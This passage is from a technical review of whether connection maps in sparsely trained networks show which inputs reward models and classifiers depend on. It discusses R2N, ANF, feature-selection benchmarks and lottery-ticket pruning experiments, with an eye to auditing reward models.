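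Other reinforcement learning studies disagree on how much the placement of connections matters. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it matters a great deal. They trained agents, removed the smallest 20% of weights across all layers, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeated the cycle. When they shuffled the positions of the remaining connections within each layer, agents tolerated much less pruning before their performance fell. Shuffling the initial weights while keeping the positions did little harm in most of their fully connected agents.

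In *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prune a network once, reactivate a few of the removed connections, and then fix the mask for the rest of training. Their method decides how many connections to reactivate in each layer but picks them at random within the layer. It beat dynamic sparse training by a median of 13.5% on continuous-control tasks. Researchers often choose a random mask to study sparsity by itself. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses one to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of changing the connections.

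An auditor can't infer from a sparse network's good performance that its mask has picked out the right inputs, because on some tasks a mask that carries no information about the inputs performs about as well.

### How much of the gain belongs to the reward model

Return is also an indirect measure of a reward model, because it depends on the actor and critics as well. Noise reaches those networks too, and R2N makes them sparse. Muslimani and colleagues separated the two effects on Cheetah-run:

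| | Dense actor and critics | Sparse actor and critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward model | 238 | 327 |
| Sparse reward model | 265 | 385 |

Making the reward model sparse added 27 points when the actor and critics were dense, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 33). It added almost 60 points when the actor and critics were sparse, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). A sparse reward model therefore seems to help, but the benefit is clear only when the rest of the system can also handle the noise. Making only the actor and critics sparse helped more than making only the reward model sparse.

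Return only loosely tracks the quality of the reward model. R2N's return on Cheetah-run was 498 after 200 comparisons and 416 after 10,000. More comparisons should give a better reward model, so something else must be limiting the robot or adding variation between batches of runs. Muslimani and colleagues don't report how accurately the reward models ranked new pairs of clips, which would be a more direct measure of their quality.

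### Where the connections went

The evidence about the map itself comes from plots of the average number of connections per feature during training. Relevant and noise features start with the same average, which then rises quickly for relevant features and falls for noise features. Muslimani and colleagues show this for the reward model, actor and critics on Cheetah-run and Walker-walk. ANF's critics follow the same pattern. In Grooten and colleagues' plot for HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the average for relevant features climbs from about 51 connections towards 140, out of a possible 256.

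The shift is real, and it is the best evidence that dynamic sparse training moves connections in the right direction. But it is far from producing a clean list, and on Cheetah-run no training method could have produced one. The reward model receives 171 state features and 6 actions, so it has 177 inputs. With 128 units in the first hidden layer and 20% of the positions filled, each network has

$$177 \times 128 \times 0.2 \approx 4{,}531$$

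connections. Only 23 of the inputs are real: 17 state features and the 6 actions. Each can have at most one connection to each unit, so together they can hold

$$23 \times 128 = 2{,}944.$$

At least 1,587 connections, or 35% of the total, must therefore be attached to noise features. R2N keeps the total constant, so it can't delete unneeded connections without adding others.

In principle, all 1,587 connections could be on 13 noise features, leaving the other 141 with none. That would show that the reward model doesn't depend on those 141, because an input with no connections can't affect the output. But the chance that a given input starts with no connections is about $0.8^{128}$, or four in ten trillion. To disconnect an input, training would have to remove all of its roughly 26 connections and never grow another, in all three networks of the ensemble. R2N has no group penalty to encourage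 this.

By the same arithmetic, some connections must go to noise inputs whenever the share of real inputs is smaller than the share of filled positions. This happens on Cheetah-run, where 13% of the inputs are real and 20% of the positions are filled. With 70% noise, the real inputs would have had room for every connection, but Muslimani and colleagues published connection plots for only two tasks, both with 90% noise.

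Noise features kept far more connections than this minimum. In *Dynamic Sparsity for Robust Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a short early account of R2N, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) plot the average number of connections per relevant feature, which rises from about 50 to nearly 100. With 128 units the average would start at 26, so the plotted layer seems to have had 256 units. That doubles all the counts above and leaves the percentages unchanged. The network would then have 9,062 input connections. If the 23 real inputs averaged 100 each, they would hold 2,300, and the 154 noise features would hold the other 6,762.

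That is about 44 connections per noise feature, down from 51. The noise features' share of all connections would have fallen from 87% to about 75%. Lack of room on real inputs explains only part of this, because about 60% of the positions there would still have been empty.

Turnover probably explains some of the rest. Each update replaces a fifth of the connections, and RigL chooses the new positions by their gradients on a limited sample of comparisons. In such a sample, the gradient on a noise feature's weight is never exactly zero. By the end of training, about nine in ten empty positions are on noise features, so some will have large gradients by chance, and RigL will add connections there. The next update may drop these connections, but it will also add others on noise features.

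### Spare connections

Leftover connections to noise can help a robot that has to keep learning. Grooten and colleagues shuffled the inputs after every million steps, so real signals arrived at inputs that had carried noise. The average number of connections to relevant features fell almost to its starting value and then recovered. They see an advantage in ANF not having removed every connection to noise, because the robot already had some "spare" connections to the inputs that became relevant.

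A spare connection appears on an auditor's list without an explanation. It may have no effect on the score now but gain one if the developer continues training on new preferences. Auditors would therefore need to repeat the audit after any further training, even if the first connection map was accurate.

A developer who wanted a cleaner map of what a model depends on could use fewer connections. Grooten and colleagues tried matching the sparsity of the input layer to the fraction of noise, which at 90% noise means half as many connections as at their usual 80% sparsity. On HalfCheetah this lowered ANF's return slightly at 90% noise, from 11,914 to 11,041, and raised it at 98%, from 9,250 to 10,090. At 99% it lowered the return from 10,007 to 8,641. They kept 80% sparsity for their main experiments, partly because the fraction of noise in a robot's input is normally unknown. An auditor wouldn't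 know the fraction of noise in a reward model's input either. Still, if returns hold up this well, developers could train several versions at different sparsities and check which features remain connected in all of them.

### What averages can hide

Some relevant features can have few connections even when the average for relevant features is high. Suppose 8 of the 17 real state features had 170 connections each and the other 9 had 38. The average would be 100, as in the plot, but those 9 would each have fewer connections than the typical noise feature. An auditor who used the noise features as a cut-off would miss them.

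Something like this happened in ANF. Grooten and colleagues plotted the number of connections from each input to the actor on HalfCheetah, and several of the 17 real features finished with fewer than the 51 connections they each started with. They conclude that these features are redundant and that ANF treats them much like noise. That may be right, but they didn't test it by removing the features and observing what the robot did.

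Vischer and colleagues came closest to such a test. They pruned agents repeatedly, which removed some inputs entirely, and then trained new agents on the remaining inputs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pruning removed the cart's position and speed, and new agents learned the task from the pole's angle and angular speed alone. A simulated walker reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs. Sparse training can evidently find inputs that are enough for a task, but this is little evidence of which inputs an agent uses when it has all of them, or how much it relies on each.

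Which inputs the method kept also depended on the scale of the initial weights. Common ways of setting these weights give smaller values to layers with more inputs, and Vischer and colleagues removed the smallest weights in the whole network. A layer could therefore lose more connections just because its weights started smaller. When the first layer's initial weights were divided by ten, the method reliably found the compact sets of inputs. Dividing by much more made it remove too many inputs.

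In these experiments, "relevant" loosely means every feature from the original simulation, whether or not the task needs it. In the version of Humanoid that Grooten and colleagues used, a known fault makes all the contact-force features zero at every moment, yet they still count as relevant. The label is even looser for a reward model. The true reward in Cheetah-run is the robot's forward speed, up to a cap, so a reward model could do almost perfectly with the one feature that records speed, even though joint angles matter for running.

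This allows a stricter test on Cheetah-run than the published plots provide. A good map of the reward model should show far more connections for forward speed than for any other feature. If joint angles had just as many connections, either the map would be misleading or the reward model would be using the angles as proxies for speed. The average over all 17 features would not show whether forward speed stood out.

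### Noise that behaves more like real inputs

Independent random numbers are about the easiest irrelevant inputs to reject, because they don't correlate with anything and so can't serve as proxies. The irrepresentable condition for the lasso sets a limit of 1 on each irrelevant feature's total, and the total for each noise feature is zero.

Comparing clips makes planted noise features even easier to reject, because a linear reward model learns only from the difference between a feature's totals over the two clips. Over 50 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 1 mostly averages out, and the two totals typically differ by about 10. If the temperature in the tidying robot's toy room stayed constant during each clip but varied between clips with the same standard deviation, its totals would typically differ by about 71. A slowly changing irrelevant feature therefore pulls on its weight about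 seven times as strongly as the planted noise does, and neither R2N nor ANF has been tested with one.

Both teams also tried noise that imitates real features. They recorded the distribution of each real feature's values in a trained robot and drew the noise from those distributions. With 4,000 comparisons on Cheetah-run, R2N's return fell from 434 under ordinary noise to 220, and dense PEBBLE's fell from 263 to 94. On Walker-walk, R2N lost its advantage over PEBBLE, even with 10,000 comparisons. This noise imitates only the distribution of values. Each draw is independent of the real features and of the previous time step, so these experiments don't test proxies for real features or noise that changes slowly.

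ANF also does worse when the noise is not centred on zero. Grooten and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, with 98% of the features noise. ANF's return fell from 9,250 with zero-mean noise to 5,642 when the mean was 1 and 637 when it was 4. The dense network did worse than ANF in every case. They argue that weights on noise should still shrink towards zero, because noise pushes them up in some examples and down in others, but they prove this only for a linear model that is already close to the right answer. A feature that is always near 4 also behaves partly like a constant, which a network can use. Subtracting the mean from every input beforehand would remove this problem, but developers who feed in raw quantities such as word counts, which are never centred on zero, would still have it.

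ANF was more robust to stronger noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 16 instead of 1, ANF still did almost as well on HalfCheetah as the dense network did with ordinary noise. R2N might be less robust, though Muslimani and colleagues didn't test this. RigL adds connections where gradients are large, and inputs with large values tend to produce large gradients.

Without planted noise, R2N had a return of 710 on Cheetah-run and dense PEBBLE had 765. The published one-sided test of whether R2N is better gives p = 0.975, so a test in the other direction would favour the dense network with p = 0.025. Results without noise varied between tasks, and R2N did better on Humanoid-stand. In many practical reward models, most inputs carry at least some information, so the noise-free case may be closer to an auditor's than one where nine inputs in ten are random numbers. No connection maps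 have been published for the noise-free case.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the number of connections a feature has with how much the feature affects the score. Without that comparison, a surviving connection to planted noise is ambiguous, even though the noise is known to be irrelevant to the task. The score may not depend on the feature, in which case the map is misleading. Or the reward model may have memorised accidental patterns in the noise, so that its score does change with the feature. In that case the map is right and shows a fault in the reward model.

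An ablation test would show how well the connections indicate which inputs the reward model depends on. For each of the 177 inputs on Cheetah-run, a researcher could shuffle that input's values across time steps, leaving the others unchanged, and measure how much the scores change. Comparing the inputs' ranks by this effect with their ranks by connection count and by input strength would show how often a highly ranked input has little effect and how often a low-ranked one has a large effect. It would also show whether weights are a better guide than counts, which the published plots can't show because they give only counts. Repeating the test on the networks with fixed random masks would provide a baseline, because the movement of connections couldn't explain any agreement between counts and effects in those networks.

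The test would take little effort or compute, because Muslimani and colleagues have released their code and a full training run takes 20 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor. No later study appears to have run it.

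## Feature-selection benchmarks: do the strongest inputs carry the information?

Feature selection means choosing a small set of inputs that is enough for a prediction, such as the 100 most informative words out of 5,000 for sorting messages by topic. Researchers have tested sparse networks on this task far more often than on reward models, so most of the evidence about input strength comes from it. That evidence is fairly good that inputs with high strength carry useful information, but it doesn't establish that the trained network depends on them, because the standard test trains a new classifier on the chosen features rather than using the original network.

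### How sparse networks rank features

QuickSelection, the method for which Atashgahi and colleagues introduced input strength, doesn't use labels. It trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units:

1. Add random noise to each example and train the network to reconstruct the clean version.
2. After each pass through the data, replace a fifth of the connections using SET.
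3. After training, keep the inputs with the highest strength.

Ranking features by strength worked very well on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features. Five of them are informative, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Atashgahi and colleagues removed features one at a time, weakest first, and trained a new classifier at each step. Accuracy peaked when 480 features had been removed. When they removed the strongest features first, accuracy fell to chance after 20 removals.

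The autoencoder was trained without the labels, so it can't have favoured the 20 features because they predict the labels. It probably favoured them because they predict one another, whereas independent noise doesn't predict any other feature. Among a reward model's inputs, an answer's length and number of paragraphs also predict each other, whether or not either should affect the score.

WAST, the method of Sokar and colleagues, needs only 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for QuickSelection. It keeps a running score for each input, and after every batch of examples it adds

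$$\lambda\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\right| + (1-\lambda)\sum_j |W_{ij}|,$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the network's reconstruction of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. WAST drops small weights on low-scoring inputs, adds connections to high-scoring ones, and ranks the features by their final scores.

Neither the weights nor the gradient was enough alone on every dataset. Without the gradient, WAST's accuracy on Madelon fell from 83.3% to 55.5%, where guessing gives about 50%. Without the weights, its accuracy on SMK, a gene-expression dataset, fell from 84.7% to 75.3%. Yet QuickSelection, which uses only weights, reached 82.1% on Madelon in the same study. A likely reason for the difference is that WAST adds connections to inputs that already score well, so without the gradient it may reinforce inputs that were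 strong early on by chance. An auditor would therefore need to know how the training algorithm placed the connections before relying on their strength.

*Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (Atashgahi, Zhang et al., 2023) presents NeuroFS, which uses labels and removes whole inputs. After each pass through the data, NeuroFS disconnects the inputs with the lowest strength, then reconnects some inactive inputs whose absent connections have the largest gradients. It disconnects more inputs than it reconnects for the first 65% of training, then keeps the number of connected inputs constant. At the end, it selects the strongest inputs that are still connected.

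NeuroFS thus produces empty columns, which ordinary sparse training almost never does, and the finished network can't depend on the disconnected inputs. But it leaves many more inputs connected than it selects. When it selects 50 pixels from 784-pixel images, the default settings leave 206 connected, so an auditor who saw only the list of selected pixels would miss 156 that the network can still use. *Embedded Federated Feature Selection with Dynamic Sparse Training*, a 2025 method for data spread over several devices, also ranks inputs by strength and leaves a similar surplus of unselected inputs connected.

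Atashgahi and colleagues also trained five networks on handwritten digits, each starting from a different random mask. The input layers ended up fairly similar, but the hidden layers stayed very different. The similarity of the input layers is encouraging for connection maps, although the blank pixels at the edges of the images make agreement easier.

### Input strength against gradients

The broadest test of input strength comes from Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*. They trained dense, SET and RigL classifiers on 18 datasets, including images, text, gene expression and sensor readings. They then ranked the features by input strength and by attribution, which here means the size of the gradient of the outputs with respect to the feature:

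$$a_i = \sum_c \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class $c$ and $m$ is the number of examples. They added up both scores over the whole of training. Finally, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that isn't a neural network, on the top 100 features. They gave all features the same mean and variance beforehand, so units of measurement couldn't distort the weights.

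The table gives the SVM's accuracy, in per cent, on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Dense, strength | Dense, attribution | SET, strength | SET, attribution | RigL, strength | RigL, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Yale (faces) | 70.0 | 63.9 | 74.6 | 65.8 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| BASEHOCK (text) | 90.0 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
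| PCMAC (text) | 82.3 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 79.3 | 81.7 |
| CLL (genes) | 86.5 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| Carcinom (genes) | 90.0 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Madelon (artificial) | 84.4 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that attribution generally does better than strength. Under SET, attribution scored higher on 12 of the 18 datasets, but never by more than 2.2 points. Strength scored 8.8 points higher on Yale and 5.7 higher on Carcinom, and its average over all 18 datasets was 0.8 points higher. Many of these differences could be due to chance. Yale has only 33 test images, so 8.8 points is about three images, and the gap on PCMAC is smaller than the variation between runs.

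Sparsity seemed to make an input's strength a better guide to how much information it carries, at least under SET, which beat the dense network on 12 datasets and tied on MNIST. RigL, which R2N uses, did worse than the dense network on all three text datasets. On those datasets, RigL's rankings began to deteriorate above 50% sparsity, while SET's kept improving.

On Madelon, the dense network beat both sparse ones. Only 20 of the features carry information, so even a perfect list of 100 features includes 80 that are noise. The sparse networks' lower accuracy suggests that they missed some of the 20, or chose noise features that happened to match the training labels. QuickSelection had the opposite result on Madelon, where a sparse autoencoder did well and a dense one did badly, so sparsity doesn't reliably separate signal from noise, even on the same data.

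Atashgahi and colleagues also generated data with 200 features, 100 of them informative, and counted how many informative features each method ranked in its top 100. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, input strength found more of them than attribution did, in both dense and sparse networks. This is the study's best support for input strength, because it doesn't depend on how well an SVM performs with the selected features.

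### Reading only the finished weights

An auditor usually has the finished model but no record of its training. Adding up scores over training can give quite different results from using the final weights, as it did on BASEHOCK.

| Network | Strength, whole of training | Strength, final weights | Attribution, whole of training | Attribution, final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90.0 | 74.3 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
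| SET | 93.8 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| RigL | 84.6 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |

The dense network's final weights are a poor guide to which words are useful. SET's final weights are almost as good a guide as its full history, and RigL's are better than its history on this dataset.

The choice also changes which score is better. With the final scores under SET, input strength beats gradient attribution on 14 of the 18 datasets and averages 2.2 points higher across all 18. Under RigL, each does better on nine. So for an auditor with only a finished sparse network, input strength compares better with gradient attribution than the study's main results suggest.

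Atashgahi and colleagues recommend using the history of the weights during training because it usually selects more useful features. An auditor could ask the developer for copies of the network saved throughout training. But a feature that the network used early and later dropped would keep much of its score, even if it had no connections left at the end. The final weights are therefore the right ones to examine for what the model depends on now, even when they select less useful features.

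### Methods that remove whole features

Some methods aim to disconnect features completely, instead of leaving each with a few connections. LassoNet, by Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), adds a direct connection from each feature to the output, alongside the hidden layers. If feature $j$ has direct weight $\theta_j$, all its first-layer weights have to satisfy

$$|W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j|,$$

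where $M$ is 10 by default. With a direct weight of 0.05, for example, no first-layer weight can exceed 0.5. A penalty on the direct weights drives some of them to exactly zero, and the limit then forces the feature's other weights to zero as well. Training starts with a dense network and gradually raises the penalty, which produces a series of networks with fewer and fewer features.

Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 noise features to the 13 real ones in a dataset of Boston house prices. The network with the lowest test error kept 13 features, 12 of them real. It doesn't use the other real feature, so an auditor wouldn't count that feature as a miss. The noise feature it kept is worth checking, because the network may have learned a chance pattern from it.

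*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, a 2018 paper, multiplies each feature by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$z_i = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_i + \varepsilon_i)).$$

Training adjusts $\mu_i$, while $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise that is dropped after training. A penalty on the chance that each gate is open pushes unhelpful gates towards zero. On artificial data, every gate ended at 0 or 1, which would give a clear list of selected inputs. When the signal is weak, the paper recommends stopping early and using a cut-off such as 0.5.

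In their own experiments, Atashgahi and colleagues found that some gates settled at small values rather than zero, so every input still contributed to the output. A feature behind a gate of 0.3 would fall below the cut-off, but the network still receives 30% of its value. A developer would have to set such gates to zero and check that the model still works before an auditor could treat those features as absent. Stochastic gates are still used, for instance in *GRAFT* (2026), which predicts survival times.

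LassoNet looks like a better starting point for an audit than dynamic sparse training, because it gives exact zeros without choosing worse features. In Atashgahi and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest accuracy on 10 datasets. SET with attribution did best on seven, the ordinary lasso on one and stochastic gates on none. However, SET with attribution needed 88% less computation than LassoNet on average. A newer method in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025), which gates all of a feature's first-layer weights together, selected better features than LassoNet in almost all settings on six datasets.

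### Harder decoys

Pure noise is an easy test for feature selection, as it was for the simulated robots. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) added three kinds of extra features to 12 real datasets: random noise, copies of real features with noise added, and products of pairs of real features. Every method tested selected fewer random features than noisy copies or products. The noisy copies are the most relevant to an audit, because each is a proxy for the original feature.

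When half the features were random, methods that penalise first-layer weights did worse than a simple statistical test of each feature on its own. Among the ten options, the group lasso had an average rank of 4.9 and the test had 2.7. Cherepanova and colleagues propose penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to each input instead of the weights. Their method tied for the best average rank with random features, at 2.3, and chose significantly better features than earlier methods when the extra features were noisy copies or products of the original ones.

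Features that matter only in combination are even harder to find. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on a few relevant features hidden among up to 2,000 decoys, with 1,000 examples to learn from. In one dataset, the label is positive when exactly one of two features is above 0.5, so neither feature is informative alone. Most of the neural selection methods and gradient-based attributions did badly even with relatively few decoys. LassoNet was among the best methods, along with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

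The benchmark counts a low rank for either of those two features as an error. But if the network never learned the pattern, its output may not depend on either feature, and the low rank would be correct.

### Useful features and features in use

The same problem affects the SVM tests. Suppose a reward model receives an answer's length in both words and characters, but uses only the character count. An SVM could predict people's preferences almost as well from a list that included the word count instead, so the wrong list would get nearly full marks. A developer who acted on it would remove the word count and leave the length bias in place. A correct list for a badly trained model would get a low mark, because the features that model uses predict preferences poorly.

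Retraining can lead researchers to confuse which inputs a trained network relies on with which inputs are useful for training a new one. *REACH* (2026), which uses a network to estimate how radio signals change between vehicles, trained new networks on different sets of inputs. Those given the largest inputs did worse than those given randomly chosen ones. The paper infers that "the network" doesn't rely on the largest inputs, but the experiment shows only that they are less useful than random ones for training a new network.

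To test which features a trained network depends on, researchers keep the network fixed and change its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes two common versions of this test. One removes the top-ranked features, the other keeps only those features, and both measure how far the prediction falls. Either change can produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, which is one reason researchers retrain the network on the altered inputs. But the retrained network may depend on different features from the original.

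Several recent studies do test the original network:

- *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) blacks out the pixels its image classifier selected and compares the result with the classifier's own earlier prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. The classifier had trained on partly masked images, so blacked-out pixels were not new to it.
- *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) sets the top-ranked features to zero in trained networks. Accuracy or other task scores fell further than when the same number of random features were set to zero.
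- *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) builds the test into training, so that the network learns to select inputs that are enough to reproduce its own prediction. In the strictest version, an adversary chooses the values of all the other inputs.

Training a network to select its own inputs can also hide a dependence. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes networks that choose different features for each example and replace the rest with zero. In some of its tests, one feature acts as a switch between two rules. The network can leave the switch out in one of the two cases and use the zero that replaces it as a code for that case. The switch is then missing from the selected features half the time, with no loss of accuracy. A fixed mask can't carry this signal because it is the same for every example.

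None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, compares input strength with dependence in a dynamically sparse network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes close, because it compares three attribution methods with a raw-weight baseline. However, it tests them on small classifiers trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, where the sparsity is mainly in the activations rather than the weights.

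## Pruning studies with random masks and dense controls

Feature-selection benchmarks test the top-ranked features. Pruning researchers have tested the mask itself, mostly on image classifiers, using random masks as a control much as the R2N experiments do. Other experiments compare a pruned network with the dense network it came from to see whether a description of one fits the other.

### Lottery tickets

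The main reason to think that pruning finds special masks came from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They pruned a trained network, reset the surviving weights to their starting values, and trained it again, a procedure that Vischer and colleagues later applied to agents. If the pruned network matched the dense network's accuracy without needing more training steps, they called it a winning ticket.

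The cycle was repeated on a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, and each round removed about 20% of the remaining weights. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. With 3.6% left, it still matched the dense network's accuracy. Networks with random masks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as they got sparser.

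In another control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new starting weights. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as these networks and was half a percentage point more accurate. If the mask only recorded which pixels matter, it should have worked about as well with any starting weights. Part of its value evidently came from how the positions of the remaining weights matched their starting values, which a connection map doesn't show.

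### Shuffled masks

Larger image classifiers gave a less flattering result. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested lottery tickets alongside SNIP and GraSP, two methods that use gradients to choose a mask before training. They ran two checks on each method:

1. Choose the mask using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then train on the real images.
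2. Choose the mask normally, then shuffle its ones and zeros within each layer.

Neither check lowered the final accuracy. Su and colleagues then drew masks at random instead of using the pruning methods. They used a simple formula to set the share of weights kept in each layer, with smaller shares in deeper layers. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The dense network reached 94.6%.

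| Weights removed | Lottery ticket | SNIP | GraSP | Random mask | Learning-rate rewinding | Rewinding, weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| 95% | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| 98% | 88.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 88.5 |

Learning-rate rewinding is the only method here that clearly beats a random mask. Like the method of Han and colleagues, it retrains the surviving weights from their trained values. In the last column, Su and colleagues kept its mask but shuffled the trained weights among the surviving positions, and the result was slightly worse than a random mask at every sparsity. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from having the trained weights in the right places, although the comparison isn't exact, because the two masks also keep different shares of each layer. Su and colleagues conclude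 from the drop that the architecture of these networks matters, but this experiment didn't change the architecture.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) shuffled the masks produced by pruning methods applied before training and by the same methods applied after training. They also tested SynFlow, which scores connections by path magnitude.

| Pruning method | Applied | Accuracy after shuffling within layers |
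|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow | Before training | Unchanged or higher |
| Magnitude | After training | Lower |
| SNIP | After training | Slightly lower or unchanged on two networks, clearly lower on a third |
| GraSP | After training | Mostly unchanged |
| SynFlow | After training | Higher on one network, lower on two at high sparsity |

When applied before training, these methods usefully determined only how many weights to remove from each layer. GraSP did equally well when Frankle and colleagues inverted it to keep the weights it scored as least important. Singh and Liu (2021) add in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* that shuffling these methods' masks hardly changes the distribution of the surviving weights.

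Magnitude pruning is sensitive to shuffling the mask when it is done after training, but not before. On a trained ResNet-20, it could remove 73.8% of the weights without losing accuracy, but only 49% when Frankle and colleagues shuffled the mask. This sensitivity appeared after about 5,000 of the 62,600 training steps. Weight sizes are random before training, so it makes sense that the positions of the largest weights carry no information about the task.

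These convolutional networks slide the same small filters over the whole image, so no first-layer weight belongs to a particular pixel, whereas every weight in a connection map belongs to one feature. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a fully connected network trained on digits. Shuffling the masks chosen before training reduced accuracy only at the most extreme sparsities, if at all. Shuffling the masks from magnitude pruning after training reduced it at much lower sparsities. This result is the best support for connection maps from shuffling experiments, though Frankle and colleagues warn that results on digits often don't carry over to larger problems.

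Newer methods can do better early on. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that its ResNet-20 masks lose accuracy when shuffled, especially at high sparsity.

As with feature selection, a test that retrains the network can't show which features the original depends on. Shuffling also moves every connection in a layer at once, so a drop in performance doesn't show which connections mattered. To test a reward model's map, a developer could shuffle only the first layer and retrain. If the new model predicted preferences equally well, as the fixed random masks in the R2N experiments suggest it sometimes would, the map would be poor evidence of what people's preferences depend on, though it might still accurately list the inputs the original model uses.

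### Agreement between training runs

If a mask reflected only the task, separate training runs should produce similar masks. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, drew five sets of starting weights and ran the lottery ticket procedure five times from each. Runs from the same starting weights differed only in random details such as the order of the training examples, yet their masks overlapped about as much as random masks would. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, masks that pruned 80% of the weights would overlap by about 10% by chance, and most layers stayed close to that. The small first layer varied more, with a few overlaps at 26%. By the third round of pruning, no connection appeared in all five masks.

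When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets from the same starting weights. The task can't explain that similarity, so the shared starting weights probably do. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports that changing the order of the training data changes which weights magnitude pruning removes, even with fixed starting weights. The masks also depend on the pruning method. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) compares masks that several methods produced from the same random seed. For one method, the most similar masks came from a near-identical variant of that method.

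These comparisons make connection maps look less reliable than they are, because hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose one run connects "toys on the floor" to hidden units 1 and 2, and "room temperature" to unit 3. Another run connects toys to units 3 and 4, and temperature to unit 1. The two masks have no connection in common, yet both give toys two connections and temperature one. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect these counts, and it doesn't affect input strength either.

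Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that the order of the units explains part of the disagreement between masks. They trained two dense networks from different starting weights, paired the hidden units that responded most similarly, and reordered one network's mask to match the other. Sparse networks trained with the reordered mask were more accurate than those trained with the original mask, and the gap grew with sparsity. The method worked well only from weights taken partway through the dense network's training, not from completely random weights.

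Grosse and Backes argued that their masks weren't reordered versions of one another, because the pruned networks gave different outputs. But different outputs rule out only exact reordered copies. Two networks could use nearly the same features in a different order and still give different outputs.

Auditors should therefore compare each feature's total across runs, not the individual connections. If a feature ranks high in one run and low in another, both maps may be right, because the two reward models may use different features. The auditor then has to examine the model that the developer will deploy rather than rely on a map of another run.

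### Explaining a dense model or deploying a sparse one

If a developer deploys a sparse reward model, the connection map at least describes the model in use. But a developer could instead deploy a dense model and give the auditor a pruned copy that is easier to inspect. The map would then describe only the copy, and an empty column in it would guarantee nothing about the dense model, which still has all the weights that pruning removed.

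A pruned model can differ greatly from the original on particular inputs. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned DeiT-III, an image classifier that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do. The main pruning method was Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Removing 70% of the weights, with no further training, cut accuracy on images of American alligators from 92% to 48%.

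Developers usually finetune a pruned model, which means training it a little further to recover accuracy. After two passes through the training data, Zhang's 70% sparse model was 80.4% accurate, compared with 83.7% for the original. Its top prediction still differed from the original's on 12% of images. A dense model that Zhang finetuned in the same way, without pruning, differed from the original on 10%, so pruning wasn't the main reason for the difference.

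Zhang also tried distillation, which trains the pruned model to copy the dense model's predictions instead of learning from the labels. This reduced the disagreement to 9%, so an auditor who has to work with a pruned copy should ask for a distilled one.

At 90% sparsity, even the distilled model disagreed with the original on a third of images. Finetuned models at that sparsity lost far more accuracy on some classes than on others, and Wanda and magnitude pruning harmed mostly the same classes (rank correlation 0.81). At 70% sparsity, once finetuning had recovered most of the accuracy, the changes in individual classes' accuracy were small, about as large as those from finetuning alone.

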